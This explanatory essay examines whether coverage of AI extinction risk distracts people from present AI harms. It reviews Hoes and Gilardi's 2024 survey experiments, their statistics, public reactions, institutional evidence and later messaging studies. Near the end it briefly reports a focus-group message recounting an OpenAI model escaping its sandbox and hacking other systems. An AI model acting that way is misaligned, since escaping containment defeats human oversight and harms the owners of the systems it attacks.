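It is also unclear which side of the AI debate counts as alarmist, since the word could equally describe people who predict human extinction and critics who warn that such predictions distract the public. Hoes had argued in the thesis that news coverage of misinformation could itself do harm. On AI, Hoes and Gilardi concluded nearly the opposite, that concerns about the effects of alarmist coverage "may be exaggerated".

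## Does talk of AI catastrophe distract people from present harms?

In three experiments in 2024, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading a few headlines about AI catastrophe did not seem to make people much less concerned about AI's present harms, although one result suggested the opposite. The experiments cannot show whether talk of extinction diverts newspapers, funders or lawmakers from those harms, as many critics fear.

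### What do critics mean by distraction?

The distraction hypothesis became prominent in 2023. That May, leading AI scientists and company heads signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The next month, *Nature* published an editorial titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors compared such warnings to "a magician's sleight of hand" (quoted by the philosopher Huw Price in *Big bang, low bar*, 2024). They also argued that the idea of an all-powerful AI helps technology firms because it attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation.

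Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, and the linguist Emily M. Bender made a similar case in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The harms they list include wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft through management software. They accuse AI companies of producing pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". Bender still held this view in May 2026, when Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* quoted her dismissing the companies' warnings as "unsubstantiated claims of power".

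These critics make several claims at once, and each needs different evidence:

- **Public concern.** People who hear about extinction may worry less about bias or job loss.
- **Media space.** Stories about future disasters may take the place of stories about present harms. In University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, ethicists blame both technology leaders and the reporters who invite their predictions.
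- **Money.** Funders may pay for research on catastrophe instead of work on current problems.
- **Lawmakers' time.** Politicians may write rules for future systems and neglect the ones already in use.

Hoes and Gilardi tested only the claim about public concern. Hanna and Bender address the public too, but their main worry is regulation.

### The three experiments

Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided participants into four groups. The first read five headlines about AI's existential risks, along with the opening lines of the articles. The second read the same number about its immediate risks, and the third about its benefits. The control group read none. To keep the style consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like those in the *New York Times*.

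They recruited all participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They balanced the samples by gender and ideology and let nobody take part twice. The first experiment began on 1 February 2024 with 3,000 Americans. The second began on 21 May with 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third on 13 June with 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi changed their questions over time. In February, participants rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various outcomes, a measure they call capability. They then realised that people might be judging both how probable an outcome was and how bad it would be, so in May they asked about these separately. Likelihood meant the chance of the outcome within the next ten years, and impact meant how significant it would be if it happened. In June they used all three measures, partly to see whether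 the earlier results would hold up and partly to test whether people distinguish between the three.

### What did the headlines change?

In June, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is strange if they took the question literally, since a catastrophe for humanity would be far worse than job losses. Some may have doubted that the outcomes would be as bad as the headlines implied, or been thinking mainly of their own lives.

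The table shows how the answers of people who read existential headlines differed from those of the control group. A P value of 0.00 is a value below 0.005 that has been rounded to zero.

| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Difference | P | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
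| Capability, existential risks | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate risks | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Capability, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
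| Impact, immediate risks | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.00 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate risks | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

The simplest way to adjust for many hypotheses is to multiply every P value by the number of tests. June had 24 hypotheses, so 0.04 would become 0.96. The published adjustments are smaller and fit a common alternative, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, although the article's main text doesn't name it. This method ranks the P values from lowest to highest, then multiplies each by the number of tests and divides by its rank. A P value of 0.04 that ranked fourth out of 24 would become 0.04 × 24 ÷ 4, or 0.24, close to the 0.25 in the table.

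The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI was more capable of causing one. The effect was about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale in both February and June, and it remained statistically significant after the adjustment both times. The effect on the ten-point scale was not significant after the adjustment.

If existential headlines distracted people from immediate risks, ratings of those risks should fall, but they fell in only one of the seven comparisons. In the February experiment, the headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing immediate harm. The June experiment found a smaller increase, which was no longer significant after the adjustment.

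The exception is the May result for impact. People who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 of a point lower than the control group did, as the distraction hypothesis predicts. The adjusted P value of 0.051 is just above the conventional threshold of 0.05, but the evidence is about as strong as it would be at 0.049. The adjustment also favours the paper's argument against distraction, because it lowers the risk of mistaking chance for an effect but raises the risk of missing a real one.

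The better reason to doubt the May result is that the larger June experiment did not reproduce it. But the two estimates differ by 0.53 points, more than chance would usually produce. Two differences between the experiments might have contributed to the gap. Half the May participants were British, while all the June participants were American. The May participants also rated one randomly chosen statement of each kind, while the June participants rated all of them.

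Another possibility is that the headlines changed people's standard of comparison. Someone who has just read about the end of humanity may think job losses at least as likely as before and still find them small by comparison. In May the same headlines raised the perceived likelihood of immediate harms by 0.36, though that result was no longer statistically significant after adjustment.

### How strong is the evidence against distraction?

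The paper's title states that existential risk narratives "do not distract". The results section makes a weaker claim, that there is no "consistent evidence" that they do. A study that is too small can miss a real effect, so a lack of consistent evidence for distraction doesn't show that there is none.

Researchers can address this with an equivalence test. They choose the smallest effect that would matter, then check whether the data rule out effects of that size or larger. The article's main text reports neither such a test nor a calculation of the smallest effect the experiments could detect.

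However, the published coefficients and P values allow a rough estimate. For the June experiment, the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the change in ratings on the ten-point scale are about −0.2 to 0.4 for the impact of immediate risks, −0.2 to 0.3 for their likelihood and −0.1 to 0.4 for AI's capability to cause them. A fall of more than about 0.2 points is therefore hard to reconcile with the June data. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect, and stronger than the phrase "no consistent evidence" suggests. The May data imply a fall in the impact rating of between 0.1 and 0.7 points. A simple average of the May and June estimates is a fall of about 0.15 points, which would be small even if real.

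The experiments' design is a bigger limitation than their statistics. The control group read nothing, so the experiments compare news about catastrophe with no news. Outside the experiments, someone who spends five minutes reading about extinction may miss an article about biased hiring software. To measure the effect of reading one instead of the other, researchers would need to compare people who read existential headlines with people who read about immediate risks. Hoes and Gilardi had both groups, but the article's text reports no regression that compares them directly.

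People can also report being very concerned about every risk on a rating scale. If distraction means one worry displaces another, it should be easier to see when people have to choose. In the earlier experiments, Hoes and Gilardi asked participants to rank risks and invited them to sign a petition for responsible AI development, and in May they asked about support for AI policies. The main text doesn't include results for these measures, which would show people's priorities more directly than the ratings do.

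Participants saw five headlines once and answered straight away, whereas critics are worried about years of coverage. The effect of a single reading could be too small to notice, and the effects on Americans in Hoes's 2022 experiments on misinformation had disappeared within a week. The samples were large but came from people who take online surveys, who may know more about AI than most people do. All the answers date from the first half of 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now.

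### How did Hoes present the finding, and how did others respond?

Hoes said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that debate about distant dangers does not "automatically" make people less alert to current ones. Gilardi added that public debate "shouldn't be 'either-or'" and that people need to understand both kinds of risk.

On social media Hoes was blunter, writing that people "consistently prioritize current threats" such as bias, misinformation and job loss over "sci-fi doom". Calling existential risk "sci-fi doom" implies that it is fictional, but the experiments measured only people's opinions of the risks, which can be wrong.

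Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who considers the danger of extinction serious, called the phrase "beyond obnoxious and totally inappropriate" but accepted the finding. He thought the wording showed that any bias Hoes had was against the result. That is too generous, because Hoes has long argued that people exaggerate the harm done by media messages, and the result fits that view.

Mowshowitz also found the result unsurprising, since learning of a new reason to fear something rarely makes the old reasons less frightening. He objected to the conclusion that people are more concerned about immediate risks. The ratings show that people think existential risks are less *likely*, and someone can be very worried about an unlikely disaster. The criticism is fair, especially as participants rated the impact of the two kinds of risk about equally.

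The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of AI hype, admitted when the paper was published that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier, for other reasons. He distinguished the effect on individual opinions, which Hoes and Gilardi studied, from the effect on the coalitions that lobby for AI policy. In his view, neither feared effect has occurred, and campaigners on AI safety and AI ethics have often benefited from each other's work, though they are reluctant to cooperate.

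### Do newspapers, funders and lawmakers get distracted?

Evidence on institutions is weaker, because researchers cannot run randomised experiments on parliaments. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, broke the distraction argument into steps and looked for evidence of each. Critics say that talk of extinction increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate the policy debate, helps companies steer discussion towards the future and leads politicians to legislate for systems that do not exist yet. The argument holds only if these effects are real, talk of extinction causes them and they draw effort away from present harms.

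Swoboda and colleagues found little support for most of this. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold after 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both the funding and the alarm. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the reverse of what the distraction hypothesis predicts. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and job displacement. The researchers concede there may be some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased and offensive material from training data may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe.

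Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a six-month pause in AI development because of its dangers. That is a reason to check the argument closely, and the examples have a weakness. A law against deepfakes shows that politicians had not forgotten present harms, but not whether they would have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction.

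The paper relies partly on a 2023 analysis by Erich Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. He found that after existential risk became a major news story that spring, Google searches for AI ethics organisations and their leading figures mostly held steady or rose. Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave Hanna's institute $1.1 million over two years, after giving it $1 million over three years in 2021.

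Some of Grunewald's evidence suggests that talk of catastrophe does distract people. In a statistical model of the search data, greater interest in existential risk was associated with less interest in copyright, though Grunewald warned that the model leaves out other likely causes. At the British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four discussions of risk were related to existential risk, and only one covered matters such as democracy, civil rights and fairness. Grunewald answers that international summits naturally concentrate on global dangers, as do Swoboda and colleagues. They may be right, but ministers have limited time at a summit, and critics had this kind of displacement in mind.

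According to Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, international AI conferences concentrated on safety in 2023 and 2024, but policymakers turned away from existential risk at the Paris summit in 2025. The article supports this change for now because resources are limited, but it also urges policymakers to understand the existential threat. One can therefore believe that existential risks and present harms compete for attention and still take both seriously.

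Price objects to the *Nature* editorial because the fact that risks compete for attention doesn't settle which of them deserves it. The worse a possible disaster is, the less probable it has to be before people can safely ignore it. Diverting some effort from other problems would be justified if AI really might kill everyone, but diverting even a little would be a waste if the danger is negligible. Grunewald similarly concluded that the two sides really disagree about how large the risks are.

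More recent work has left open whether talk of AI catastrophe distracts institutions from present harms. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on treating AI as if it were human, contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible. Both can be true, because a government can neglect a problem that its citizens still worry about.

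### Which warnings move people?

Later researchers have mostly studied which warnings about AI persuade people, often because they want to persuade people themselves. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans that October. Each participant saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the most and least compelling in each set. Overall, messages about jobs and children did best and those about existential risk did worst, although existential risk ranked fourth of six themes among people aged 18 to 24.

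Because participants had to choose, this result is a better guide to priorities than separate ratings, and it agrees with Hoes and Gilardi's finding that immediate risks matter more to the public. It also suggests that distraction might be rare because warnings of extinction do not hold most people's attention. But the researchers did not test whether hearing one message weakens the effect of another. A message can also be weak even when people take the danger seriously, and the same paper cites polls in which about 60 per cent of people were concerned about losing control of AI.

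A longer and more personal warning can change minds about the existential risk itself. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after a Harvard event in March 2026. For about an hour, Nate Soares argued that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone and Greg Kestin presented counterarguments. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanently disempower humanity rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who knew only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them.

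The audience had chosen to attend, and people may feel pressure to agree with a speaker they have just heard. The main limitation for the distraction hypothesis is that Kestin and Soares did not ask about bias, jobs or other present harms. A few more questions would have shown whether an hour-long talk about extinction reduces concern about those harms, which reading five headlines did not.

Campaigners are now trying to combine the two kinds of warning. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious tested messages on focus groups of conservative and liberal Americans, who used dials to record their reactions. According to its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), a case for safety rules appealed to men and women of both ideologies when it moved from current problems, such as jobs, privacy and harm to children, to future catastrophe. In between,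 it described an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", the closed environment meant to contain it, and hacked others.

These focus groups were small and had no control group, so they cannot show that talk of catastrophe leaves concern about jobs intact. The story's example of an AI system that has already escaped its controls would also make the 2024 experiments harder to repeat. Hoes and Gilardi could sort headlines into present harms and speculative future ones, but this example fits both categories.
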